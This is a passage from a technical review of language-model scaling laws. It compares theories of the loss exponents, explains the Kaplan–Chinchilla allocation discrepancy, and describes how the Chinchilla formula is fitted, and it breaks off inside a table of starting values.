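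In Lin and colleagues' formula, when the model is large and the initial step size is constant, the variance falls at the same rate as the rest of the data term, so it adds to B without changing beta. This is slightly weaker than their claim that the variance is strictly smaller than the other errors and so nearly invisible in a fit. They conjecture that one-pass training hides the variance of language models in the same way. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) extends the analysis to several passes over the same samples, where the number of training steps and the number of samples become separate variables.

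*Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) sets the training algorithm aside and considers an ideal learner, with data from an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. The learner's error has two parts, one from the limited size of the model and one from estimation. The estimation error is the information the learner must gain about the model, divided by the number of examples. Larger models take more information to specify, so this error grows with N. Jeon and Van Roy still find that the best amount of data grows in proportion to model size, up to logarithmic factors. An allocation exponent near one half is therefore not evidence that the data term is independent of N.

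However, the parameter count may overstate how much a model has to learn. Finzi and colleagues bounded the information a model absorbs from its training text by adding up how far the loss on each new token exceeded the final model's loss. They did this for Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at checkpoints with about 20 tokens per parameter. The bound grew roughly as the square root of N, so the bound divided by D shrinks as the models grow, whereas N/D stays constant.

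### Manifolds and quanta

Exponents can also be derived from the geometry of the data. Images and sentences have many coordinates but vary along far fewer independent directions, so they lie near a manifold, a surface of some lower dimension d. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes that a network divides this manifold into small regions and uses extra parameters to make the regions smaller. Halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many parameters, so the width falls as N^(-1/d).

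If the network fits a flat piece to a smooth function in each region, its error is proportional to the square of the region's width. A squared-error loss is then proportional to the fourth power of the width, which gives

alpha = 4/d.

Sharma and Kaplan estimated d from the distances between neighbouring activations in a network's final layer, and compared it with measured exponents for small synthetic problems, image classifiers and GPT-type language models.

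For language, the comparison depends on which exponent one uses. The 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted without a constant term implies that text has about 53 dimensions, while Chinchilla's 0.34 implies about 12. A measurement of d can therefore appear to confirm or contradict the theory depending on the method used to fit the loss.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) traces both the parameter exponent and the data exponent to d, the intrinsic dimension of the data. It also reports that merging the classes of an image dataset into broader ones left the data exponent unchanged, which suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels. If the regions into which a model divides the data narrow at the same rate with more parameters as with more data, alpha and beta are equal and the allocation exponent is one half.

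The quantisation model of Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) replaces the smooth manifold with a list of separate skills or facts, called quanta, each of which is either learned or not. Suppose the kth most common quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(-s). A model with room for n quanta learns the n most common, and the total frequency of the rest is proportional to n^(-(s-1)). If n is proportional to N, then alpha = s-1. If a quantum needs a minimum number of examples, D tokens are enough to learn about D^(1/s) quanta, so beta = (s-1)/s. The regression theorem has the same exponents, with variances in place of frequencies.

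Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, observed this behaviour in a small network that compresses many features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them. With strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, the network represented the most frequent features and ignored the rest. Its loss matched the total frequency of the ignored features, with an exponent close to s-1. Applying the idea to a language model would require a list of its quanta and their frequencies, which is much harder to obtain than a list of artificial features.

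### Predicting the data exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, get around this by using two properties that they can measure in a corpus. The first is how much a longer context helps. If H_n is the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens, they assume that H_n approaches its limit as n^(-p). The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, which they model as n^(-q). (They write gamma for p and beta for q.)

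In a sample of D tokens, estimates of these correlations contain noise of order D^(-1/2). A model can learn to use a token n positions back only if the correlation at that distance stands out from the noise, which requires n^(-q) to be larger than D^(-1/2). The longest usable distance is therefore proportional to D^(1/(2q)). If the model predicts nearly as well as possible from the tokens within that distance, its remaining excess loss is that distance to the power -p. The data exponent is then

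beta = p/(2q).

| Corpus | p | q | Predicted beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much text makes the usable context 3.7 times as long. The predicted exponents are lower than Chinchilla's published beta, so halving the data term would take 42 times as many tokens on TinyStories and 136 times as many on WikiText, compared with 12 times as many under Chinchilla's beta.

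Cagnetta and colleagues trained a separate transformer from scratch on each amount of text from each corpus. The 95% interval for the measured exponent overlapped the predicted range at all eight WikiText points and at up to ten of the first twelve TinyStories points. They also tested the assumption that models quickly learn to use the tokens within reach. For contexts of up to 12 tokens on TinyStories, the loss did approach its limit faster than the predicted overall rate.

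The prediction uses no parameters fitted to the learning curve, so this is a more demanding test than fitting the curve. But even in the largest experiments, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens, while current models accept more than 100,000. The correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and Cagnetta and colleagues used the first. Their theory implies that beta should change once the usable context exceeds about 32 tokens.

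### One third from the softmax

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue for the opposite view. They propose that the loss has the form

L = c_t/t^(1/3) + c_w/w + c_h/h + E

where t measures training time, w is the model's width (the length of the vector that represents each token inside it) and h is its depth in layers. In their account, the data and the details of the architecture change the coefficients and leave the exponents alone. Each of the three terms rests on its own mechanism.

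The time exponent comes from the softmax, which turns a model's token scores, called logits, into probabilities. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a single layer, the student, that learns to copy the probabilities of another. When the target distribution is sharply peaked, the student's weights soon point in the right direction, and the rest of training makes its logits larger.

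Let b be the typical size of the student's logits. Once b is large, the student is uncertain only where the top two logits nearly tie. The share of such cases is proportional to 1/b, and so is the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to b is then proportional to 1/b². Since gradient descent increases b at a rate proportional to that slope,

db/dt ∝ 1/b², so b³ ∝ t and L ∝ 1/b ∝ t^(-1/3).

The only property of the data this result depends on is that the target is peaked. When Liu and colleagues calculated the loss and its slope numerically for a sharply peaked target, they found powers of 1.15 for the loss and 2.26 for the slope, instead of 1 and 2. These powers would give a time exponent of 0.35.

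The derivation holds while b is well above a lower threshold and well below the target's own value. To show that language qualifies, Liu and colleagues took Chinchilla's E of 1.69 nats as an upper limit on the entropy of the next token. Gaussian logits need a standard deviation of at least 6.87 to produce entropy that low, and the lower threshold is about 4.55. The target's value for language is therefore above the threshold, but these numbers don't guarantee a wide range between the two.

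The evidence from real models is stronger. Liu and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models at successive checkpoints and fitted a power law plus a constant to each model. The exponents were close to 1/3, and Olmo, another open family, gave similar results. After they subtracted each model's constant, the Pythia curves overlapped. Liu and Gore later estimated c_t separately for eight Pythia models and found a spread of only 5%. This gives some support for separability, because training time lowered the loss by about the same amount in small and large models. However, the derivation covers only the period when the logits are growing, and it doesn't explain why the Pythia models' loss kept falling as t^(-1/3) after their logits stopped growing partway through training.

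Training time t here is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, which is proportional to D if every run uses the same batch size, peak learning rate and shape of schedule. But developers often use larger batches for longer runs and raise the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. If the batch size grew as D^0.4, for example, t would grow as D^0.8, and the data exponent would be 0.8 times the time exponent, or about 0.27. A universal exponent in time could therefore produce different values of beta under different training recipes. Liu and colleagues suggest that this kind of mismatch explains why Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.28.

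### From width and depth to model size

The width term comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The average squared overlap between two random unit vectors in w dimensions is 1/w. In the reconstruction experiments of Liu and colleagues, a network with weak weight decay represented all the features this way, and its loss was proportional to the squared overlaps. Doubling the width therefore halved the loss for a wide range of feature frequencies, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. When the frequency of the i-th most common feature fell as i^(-s) with s above about 1.5, the exponent rose towards 2(s-1).

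*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) explains the depth term as the result of averaging errors across layers. If each of h layers makes a similar small correction with an independent error of order 1/h, the combined error is of order 1/√h. The loss is quadratic in the error near the optimum, so it is proportional to 1/h. If the layers instead traced a smooth path in small steps, the loss would fall as 1/h³ after full training.

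Measurements on Pythia support the averaging explanation. In the 410-million-parameter model, the middle layers changed 99.6% of tokens by similar small amounts. Deeper models made smaller changes per layer. Changes made by neighbouring layers were only weakly correlated, which doesn't fit a smooth path.

In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the spectrum of the data in small models that predict a value from examples in their context. They compared two forms of attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens are used. With linear attention, which drops the softmax, loss on a simple task fell with depth at a rate that depended on the spectrum. A single layer of standard nonlinear attention solved that task, so they also tried a harder one, where the answer was the average of the two best matches.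 On the harder task, the nonlinear model's loss approached a floor roughly as 1/h, where h is depth, for every spectrum they tried, while the linear model stopped improving after one or two layers. The spectrum still affected the floor and the coefficient. These results suggest that theories built on linear models may exaggerate how much exponents depend on data, at least for depth.

A transformer has about 12w²h parameters, so Liu and Gore can convert width and depth into N. Substituting h = N/(12w²), the two terms become

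c_w/w + 12 c_h w²/N.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w³ = c_w N/(24 c_h). The best width is therefore proportional to N^(1/3), and so is the best depth. At this shape the width term is twice the depth term, the ratio w/h is c_w/(2c_h), and the total is

3^(4/3) c_w^(2/3) c_h^(1/3) / N^(1/3).

So alpha = 1/3 for models that keep the best shape as they grow, but its value depends on how width and depth change with N. If a developer widened models without adding layers, the width term would fall as N^(-1/2), the depth term would stay constant, and a fit in N and D would include the depth term in E.

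If alpha and beta are both 1/3, the allocation exponent is 1/2 and the reducible loss falls as C^(-1/6). Increasing compute tenfold would then cut the reducible loss by 32%, compared with 30% under the published constants.

### The fits to Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer

Liu and Gore tested the formula on Pythia, on the Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed, and on Farseer, a set of models that all have the same ratio of width to depth. In their main fits, they fixed the exponents at the predicted values and estimated only the coefficients and E. To exclude undertrained runs, they dropped the first one or two checkpoints of each Pythia model, the 10 Chinchilla runs with the fewest tokens (out of 245), and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss (out of 404). They used only the six largest Pythia models to estimate the width and depth terms for Pythia.

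One reason to drop such runs is that the theory describes large, well-trained models. But Liu and Gore chose the Chinchilla and Farseer cut-offs by trying several and keeping the one with the smallest standard errors. This tends to select the runs that best match the fixed exponents, so close agreement afterwards is weak evidence that the exponents are right. The fits in their appendices that leave the exponents free, on the same selected runs, are more informative.

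| Runs | Exponent | Predicted | Free fit | Distance in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (four models) | Training time | 0.333 | 0.31 to 0.37 | not given |
| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 2.2 |
| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Chinchilla | Data (beta) | 0.333 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.7 |
| Farseer | Parameters (alpha) | 0.333 | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 3.3 |
| Farseer | Data (beta) | 0.333 | 0.349 ± 0.009 | 1.7 |

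Liu and Gore call these results broadly consistent with the prediction. All of them are near the predicted value, but Farseer's alpha is clearly below 1/3 if its standard error is correct. Farseer's two exponents give an allocation exponent of 0.54, so a thousandfold increase in compute would make the best model 41 times as large, compared with 32 times for an exponent of 0.5.

The standard errors look too small. In the depth study, Liu and colleagues had fitted the same formula with free exponents to about 200 of the reconstructed Chinchilla runs. They found exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The data exponent, beta, is several standard errors below the other estimate of 0.34, although both come from the same experiments. The choice of runs therefore affects beta more than the quoted errors indicate.

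The 2024 refit is compatible with exponents of 1/3. Its alpha of 0.348 and beta of 0.366 each have a standard error of 0.02, which puts them 0.7 and 1.6 standard errors above 1/3. The refit does not independently confirm the hypothesis, because it uses the same reconstructed runs. It is also compatible with other values, since the range within two standard errors of beta runs from 0.33 to 0.41. It excludes a beta between 0.14 and 0.19 for Chinchilla's data.

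Even with the exponents fixed, the compute-optimal split remains uncertain, because the best number of tokens per parameter is the cube of the ratio of the data coefficient to the parameter coefficient. Liu and Gore got 36 tokens per parameter from the Chinchilla runs when they fitted width and depth separately, and 24 when they fitted the parameter count N alone.

### Separating the two views

Liu and Gore suggest that both accounts may be right about different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are fairly flat, the softmax is nearly linear and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become peaked and the loss falls as t^(-1/3). They note that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 agree with early training, while the loss falls more steeply later.

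This is plausible, but Cagnetta and colleagues compared separate models trained on different amounts of text, rather than measuring the early part of one long run. Neither model size nor compute was meant to limit performance. The reconciliation works only if training fully on a small corpus resembles the start of training on a large one.

The gap may also come partly from how Cagnetta and colleagues fitted the loss. In their derivation, the power law applies to the loss minus its limit, but they estimated p by fitting a power law to the whole loss, which their rescaled curves also use. Fitting the whole loss lowers the exponent, as it did for Kaplan and colleagues. With Chinchilla's published constants and a model of unlimited size, the data term at 100 million tokens is 2.4 nats out of a total of 4.1. A power law fitted to the total near that point would have an exponent of 0.16, even though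 beta is 0.28. Chinchilla's constants don't apply exactly to such small corpora, but the example shows that an exponent of 0.16 and a beta near 0.3 can describe the same curve.

To test between these views, a researcher could train the same architecture on several corpora with clearly different values of p/(2q). The runs would need the same batch size and learning-rate schedule, so that training time stays proportional to D, and would have to continue well past the early stage. The fit would need a separate E for each corpus. Beta should follow p/(2q) if the data determine the exponent, but stay near 1/3 while B changes if the softmax does. Over a hundredfold increase in text, an exponent of 1/3 shrinks the data term by a factor of 4.6, and an exponent of 0.185 shrinks it by 2.3. A standard error of 0.02 would easily distinguish these exponents, but it would not reliably separate TinyStories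 at 0.185 from WikiText at 0.141, so the corpora would need to differ more than these two do.

Another test would be to train for more steps on the same text. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, the length of context a model can use depends on how much distinct text it has seen, and repeating that text cannot increase this length. Liu and Gore expect the loss to keep falling with more steps, provided the text is already large and varied enough.

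## Planning the training runs behind a fit

The fitted values of alpha and beta depend partly on how researchers plan the training runs, including the range of N and D, what they count as a parameter, how the learning rate changes during training, and how thoroughly they tune each model size. These choices largely explain why the allocation exponent a was 0.73 for Kaplan and colleagues but about 0.50 for Hoffmann and colleagues. For a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.73 calls for a model 155 times as large and 6.5 times as many tokens, while an exponent of 0.50 calls for increasing both 32-fold.

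### Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Developers usually raise it from near zero during a short warmup, then lower it gradually until training ends. This lowering, called decay, reduces the loss because smaller steps let the parameters settle.

Kaplan and colleagues used a learning rate schedule that finished decaying after 131 billion tokens. For shorter training lengths, they used losses from partway through these runs, when the learning rate was still close to its peak. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that runs planned for the shorter lengths would have reached lower losses, and that this explained why the two papers found different exponents. In their own experiments, they matched the schedule to the number of training tokens.

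Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best model size. The allocation exponent *a* depends only on where the lowest point of each IsoFLOP curve lies. If the mismatch adds 0.1 nats to every run on a curve, the curve moves up and its lowest point stays at the same model size. To change the exponent, the mismatch has to raise the loss more at some model sizes than at others, and the difference has to vary with compute.

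### Counting parameters

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes much of the disagreement to the definition of N. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding, the learned vectors a language model stores for each token in its vocabulary, out of both N and C, while Hoffmann and colleagues included it. The choice barely matters for a model with 10 billion parameters. But the embedding can make up most of a small model, and Kaplan and colleagues' models ranged from only 768 non-embedding parameters to 1.5 billion.

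In a model of width w and depth h, the embedding has w parameters for each token in the vocabulary, and the other layers have about 12w²h in total. Call this second number M. If width and depth grow in proportion, M grows as w³, so the embedding grows only as M^(1/3). The total is

N = M + ωM^(1/3)

and Pearce and Song estimated the constant ω as 47,491 from Hoffmann and colleagues' list of models. They put this expression into the Chinchilla formula, measured compute as 6MD instead of 6ND, and found the M with the lowest loss at each level of compute.

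The slope of the resulting relationship between M and compute on logarithmic axes, called the local exponent, changes with size, so the relationship is not a power law. Their equations give the following values with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues' 2024 refit.

| Non-embedding parameters (M) | Embedding parameters | Embedding's share of the total | Local allocation exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
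| 1 million | 4.7 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 22 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 47 million | 5% | 0.54 |

With all parameters counted, the same constants give 0.51 at every size. Part of the increase comes from measuring model size in M, which grows faster than the total parameter count. When M grows tenfold from 1 million to 10 million, the total grows only 3.5-fold. The rest comes from the compute count, which understates the compute used per token, most severely for small models. At low budgets, a small model trained on many tokens therefore appears to use less compute than it does, and the apparent best size is too small. This error shrinks as budgets rise, so the apparent best size grows too quickly.

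To imitate Kaplan and colleagues' study, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, not counting embeddings. They then fitted a power law to the most efficient model sizes, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' Approach 1. The exponent was 0.78 with the refit's constants and 0.74 with the original ones. The simulation extrapolates the formula a long way, since its smallest model has about a hundredth as many total parameters as the smallest on Hoffmann and colleagues' list.

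Pearce and Song also trained five real models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embedding. To test the schedule explanation, they compared a single decaying run per model, which gave 0.46, with six runs of different lengths per model, each with a matched schedule, which gave 0.49. Matching the schedule therefore raised the exponent slightly, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation implies that it should fall. Five tiny models can't establish a difference of 0.03, but leaving out the embedding changed the exponent by about eight times as much.

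### Which counting errors change alpha

The parameter counts behind the Chinchilla fit are ambiguous. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the size of each of the 50 models from its width, depth and other dimensions. The standard formula gave a different size from the published count for every model, by 3.6% to 15.2%. A formula with five attention matrices per layer instead of the usual four matched the published count for 44 of the 50.

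When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the refit with each set of parameter counts, none of the five constants changed significantly. The best number of tokens per parameter stayed near 20. It fell by 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute with the published counts and by 0.6 with counts from the standard formula, but the uncertainty is too large to say which trend is right.

Some algebra shows why errors of up to 15% did so little. Suppose the parameter term is A/N^alpha, but the researcher fits it to a wrong count N'. If N' = kN, the term equals Ak^alpha/N'^alpha, so alpha is unchanged and A absorbs the error. Overcounting every model by 10% raises A by about 3%. If instead N' = N + c, the slope of the term on logarithmic axes becomes

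alpha (N + c)/N

which differs from alpha most for the smallest models. The fit then has to settle on one exponent for a curve whose slope varies.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this case by shifting every model's parameter count up or down by as much as 40 million; the smallest model had 42 million parameters. Alpha ranged from 0.199 with the largest subtraction to 0.481 with the largest addition, and beta showed no trend. With beta at the refit's value of 0.366, these alphas give allocation exponents of 0.65 and 0.43.

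They conclude that the Chinchilla results withstand sizeable errors, which is fair for the ambiguity they found because it is close to a constant factor. Omitting the embedding from the parameter count is more like subtracting a constant, since the embedding makes up over a third of the smallest Chinchilla model and only 1% of the largest. Studies of small models that treat the embedding differently can therefore arrive at different values of alpha from identical losses.

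### Removing the gap one factor at a time

Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result and then corrected one choice at a time. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text, with budgets from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOPs. At each budget they found the model size with the lowest loss, much as Hoffmann and colleagues did in their Approach 2.

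They set out to reproduce the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured, not the 0.73 that Kaplan's team got after applying a theoretical correction for having used too large a batch.

| Set-up | a on OpenWebText2 | a on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Output layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.603 | 0.602 |
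| Decay matched to each token budget as well | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The largest change came from counting the output layer, which turns the model's final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This layer performs a full matrix multiplication for each token, while the input embedding only looks up a vector, which takes almost no computation. Kaplan and colleagues ignored both, perhaps because the two layers shared the same weights. Leaving out the output layer cuts the parameter count of Porian and colleagues' smallest model from 5.2 million to 0.33 million, but reduces that of their largest by only 8%.

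The warmup was too long for small models. It lasted 1.57 billion tokens at every size, while a model with 5 million parameters needs only about 100 million tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. At low budgets, the best option was therefore a smaller model that trained long enough to finish the warmup. Once budgets were large enough for the warmup not to matter, the best number of tokens grew slowly and the best model size grew quickly. Porian and colleagues set the warmup to one token per parameter, which lowered the exponent a by about 0.10. The exact length is not critical. In a test with 108 million parameters, every warmup from a quarter of a token to eight tokens per parameter gave a loss within 0.02 nats of the best.

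Matching the decay to the token budget, which Hoffmann and colleagues had thought essential, lowered a by only 0.03.

The remaining difference came from optimiser settings. Kaplan and colleagues used batches of about half a million tokens, so a model with 5 million parameters would finish its 100 million tokens in about 200 steps. Porian and colleagues ran 642 short experiments to find better settings for each model size. The best batch size was about 40,000 tokens for the smallest model and 1.3 million for the largest, while the best learning rate fell from 0.013 to 0.0024. Small batches also required changing the AdamW optimiser to average squared gradients over more steps. With these settings and a constant learning rate after warmup, the exponent a was 0.50 on RefinedWeb, with a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.50. The fitted power law gave a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's at Chinchilla's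 compute budget.

All these errors raised the exponent a, but through different terms of the Chinchilla formula. Leaving parameters out of the count, mostly for small models, lowers alpha. A long warmup or an oversized batch mainly hurts short runs, so the loss appears to fall faster with more tokens and beta rises. Since a = beta/(alpha + beta), either change increases a. A mistake that hurt small models at every training length would raise alpha and so lower a.

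The effect of each factor depends on the order of the corrections and on the sizes of the models. As a check, Porian and colleagues tuned the optimiser but kept the original parameter count and warmup, and got an exponent of 0.717, close to Kaplan and colleagues' adjusted value of 0.73. The way parameters are counted explains less than half of the gap in Porian and colleagues' experiments, but all of it in Pearce and Song's simulation. Pearce and Song included much smaller models, where the embedding matters more, and compared their result with 0.73, which already included the batch-size correction.

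Porian and colleagues tuned each model at 20 tokens per parameter, which might favour that ratio in the results, but they estimated that perfect tuning at every ratio would change the exponent a by less than 0.032. Scale is a bigger limitation, since Chinchilla used about 23,000 times as much compute as their largest budget. They expect all of these problems to shrink in larger models, so the corrections matter most for researchers who fit the formula to small ones.

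### How much tuning small models need

Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning a fit to small models requires. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. They used models with 67 and 134 million parameters to make decisions about the method, and kept a model with 268 million for the final test. At each size they drew configurations at random, varying the learning rate, batch size, warmup, weight decay and three other settings. They fitted the formula to the best loss at each combination of N and D.

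| Configurations per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No scaling law visible |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate one reliably |
| 64 | Law clearly visible, but weak extrapolation |
| 256 | Accurate predictions for the larger models |

Small models need a wide search because few configurations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random draws therefore have a 28% chance of including at least one such configuration for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. This threshold is loose because, if a token averages 4.5 characters, 0.1 bits per character is about 0.3 nats per token, as much as Gopher's entire reducible loss.

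Lourie and colleagues also estimated how many independent combinations of settings affect the loss near its minimum. If there are k of them, the expected gap between the best loss found and the minimum shrinks as n^(-2/k), where n is the number of configurations tried. Quadrupling n would halve the gap if k were 4, but cut it to a sixteenth if k were 1. Their estimates of k fell towards 1 as models grew, so a search that is big enough for a large model may leave a small one badly tuned.

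Such a search takes less compute than the number of runs suggests, because compute grows with the square of model size at a fixed number of tokens per parameter. By this rule, 256 runs at each of the four smallest sizes use about a third as much compute in total as a single run with a billion parameters, excluding the decay runs described below.

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, show that a scaling law can fit the losses closely even when the training runs share a systematic flaw, such as a poorly tuned learning rate. They trained models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters and compared using the best learning rate for each combination of N and D with using a single rate for all runs. The fitted laws differed dramatically, and the fit with the lowest error used a single rate, the one that was best for the largest models.

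### Why decay can matter for loss but not for allocation

Lourie and colleagues found that learning-rate decay cut the squared error of their predictions for the 268-million-parameter model by 98%, which makes the typical error about seven times smaller. Porian and colleagues found that decay changed the allocation exponent by only 0.03. These results are compatible because loss predictions depend on the height of the IsoFLOP curves, while the allocation exponent depends only on where the curves' lowest points lie.

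Learning-rate decay can make the loss fall faster with compute without changing the allocation. If decay raised both alpha and beta by 10%, the ratio beta/(alpha + beta) would stay the same, but the exponent for reducible loss against compute would rise from 0.154 to 0.169 with the original constants. Porian and colleagues similarly found that decay lowered the loss more at larger budgets and seemed to steepen its decline, while the best model sizes barely changed. The 98% figure is less certain than it looks, because it comes from a single held-out size for which Lourie and colleagues tried only 64 configurations.

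The right learning rate schedule depends on the purpose of the fit. A constant learning rate is enough to estimate the allocation exponent, and it roughly halved the compute needed for Porian and colleagues' experiments because one run supplies losses at many values of D. Forecasting the loss of a model that will train with decay requires runs that also finish with decay. Lourie and colleagues trained each configuration at a constant rate, saved it at eight points, and decayed the learning rate separately from each point. The decay runs roughly doubled the training compute, but gave each configuration losses at eight values of D, all from runs that finished with decay.

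They tried six definitions of the parameter count, which variously included or excluded the embedding, the output layer and attention compute, and found that each gave a reasonable scaling law. But the output layer makes up 93% of their smallest model, so excluding it greatly changes the relative sizes of the models. A fit with a different A and alpha can still predict the loss well after this change. The definition may therefore matter little for forecasting the loss of similar models, but it matters for comparing alpha between studies or choosing a model size. When Li and colleagues refitted Porian and colleagues' runs without embedding parameters in N, the recommended sizes differed substantially, and the difference grew with scale. Replacing a detailed count of compute with 6ND had no visible effect.

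### Choosing the range of N and D

A fit needs runs with different ratios of tokens to parameters. Suppose every run uses 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into the Chinchilla formula gives

L = E + A/N^alpha + (B/20^beta)/N^beta

which is a sum of two powers of N. Swapping the two terms leaves every predicted loss unchanged, but turns an allocation exponent of a into 1 - a. The runs could show accurately how loss falls along this one path and still be unable to show whether parameters or tokens should grow faster.

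A narrow range of ratios causes a milder form of the same problem. Li and colleagues repeated their fits using only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, then only runs with at least 22. Above 10^22 FLOPs, both sets of fits put the optimum within the range of ratios they used, below 18 for the first and above 22 for the second. A study designed around the rule of 20 tokens per parameter can therefore appear to confirm it.

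The largest models also strongly influence the fit. When Li and colleagues kept only models with up to about 100 million parameters, the predicted best ratio shifted considerably. Of the 51 scaling-law papers they surveyed, only 13 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters, and most stayed below 1 billion. Most of the papers that gave the number of data points behind each fit used fewer than 50.

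Very small models and very short runs extend the range using little compute, but warmup, tuning and parameter counts cause the most trouble in these runs. Lourie and colleagues dropped the two shortest of their eight training lengths because this noticeably improved predictions on the validation models, a safer test than the error on the fitted runs. To limit the number of compute-heavy runs, they suggest using a few widely spaced model sizes instead of many similar ones.

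### What to report with a fit

Readers often can't check these choices. Li and colleagues recorded what each of the 51 papers disclosed:

| Information | Papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| Training set-up | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| How the researchers evaluated the models | 29 |
| How they fitted the curve | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Loss values or model checkpoints | 17 |

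Fifteen papers did not explain how they counted parameters or compute, which alone can make two exponents incomparable. The survey also covers fields such as vision and reinforcement learning, so these numbers aren't specific to language-model research.

A report of a Chinchilla fit should state:

- N, D and the final loss for every run, including the runs left out of the fit and the reason for leaving them out.
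- Whether N includes the input embedding and the output layer, and how the researchers calculated C.
- The length of the warmup in tokens, the shape and length of the decay, and whether each loss comes from a finished run or from partway through a longer one.
- The batch size, learning rate and other optimiser settings at each model size, with the number of configurations tried and the values of D used for tuning.
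- The training text, the tokeniser, the number of passes over the data, and whether the loss is a smoothed training loss or comes from held-out text.
- The fitting code, including the error measure, the optimiser and its starting values.
- The error in predicting runs larger than any used in the fit.

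## Fitting the five constants

Approach 3 searches for the five constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. The constants it finds depend on how the researcher measures closeness, where the search starts and when it stops.

### The objective

For each run, the error is the log of the predicted loss minus the log of the measured loss, so an error of 0.01 means that the prediction is about 1% too high. Hoffmann and colleagues search over log A, log B and log E instead of the constants themselves. This keeps all three positive and brings them to similar sizes. The error is then

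z = LSE(log A - alpha log N, log B - beta log D, log E) - log L

where LSE (log-sum-exp) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of its arguments. Numerical libraries compute it in a way that avoids overflow when the search tries extreme values.

The objective is the sum over all runs of the Huber loss of z, which is

z²/2 if |z| is at most delta, and delta(|z| - delta/2) otherwise.

The fit penalizes small errors by their square and large errors in proportion to their size. Hoffmann and colleagues set delta, the threshold between the two, to 0.001, so the penalty is proportional for any prediction more than 0.1% off. A 10% error therefore counts about five times as much as a 2% error, whereas it would count 25 times as much if all errors were squared.

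They chose this value by testing predictions on larger runs left out of the fit. With a larger delta, the formula followed the low-compute runs too closely and predicted the larger runs poorly. A smaller delta made no difference, probably because nearly all errors were already in the proportional part. The low-compute runs, up to about 10^21 FLOPs, had the largest errors, so a small delta reduces their influence. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a delta of 0.05, which amounts to squared error for any run that the formula predicts to within 5%.

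The choice of error measure can change the fitted constants. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares three measures on the 217 reconstructed Chinchilla runs that used less than 10^21 FLOPs. Squared errors in the loss gave a beta of 0.459 and an E of 1.91. Squared errors in the log of the loss gave 0.443 and 1.89, and a Huber loss gave 0.408 and 1.83. The allocation exponent barely changed, staying between 0.557 and 0.567, because alpha fell along with beta in the Huber fit.

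### Starting points and the optimiser

The objective has many local minima, so Hoffmann and colleagues start the search from every combination of these values:

| Quantity | Starting values |
|---|---|
| alpha | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 |
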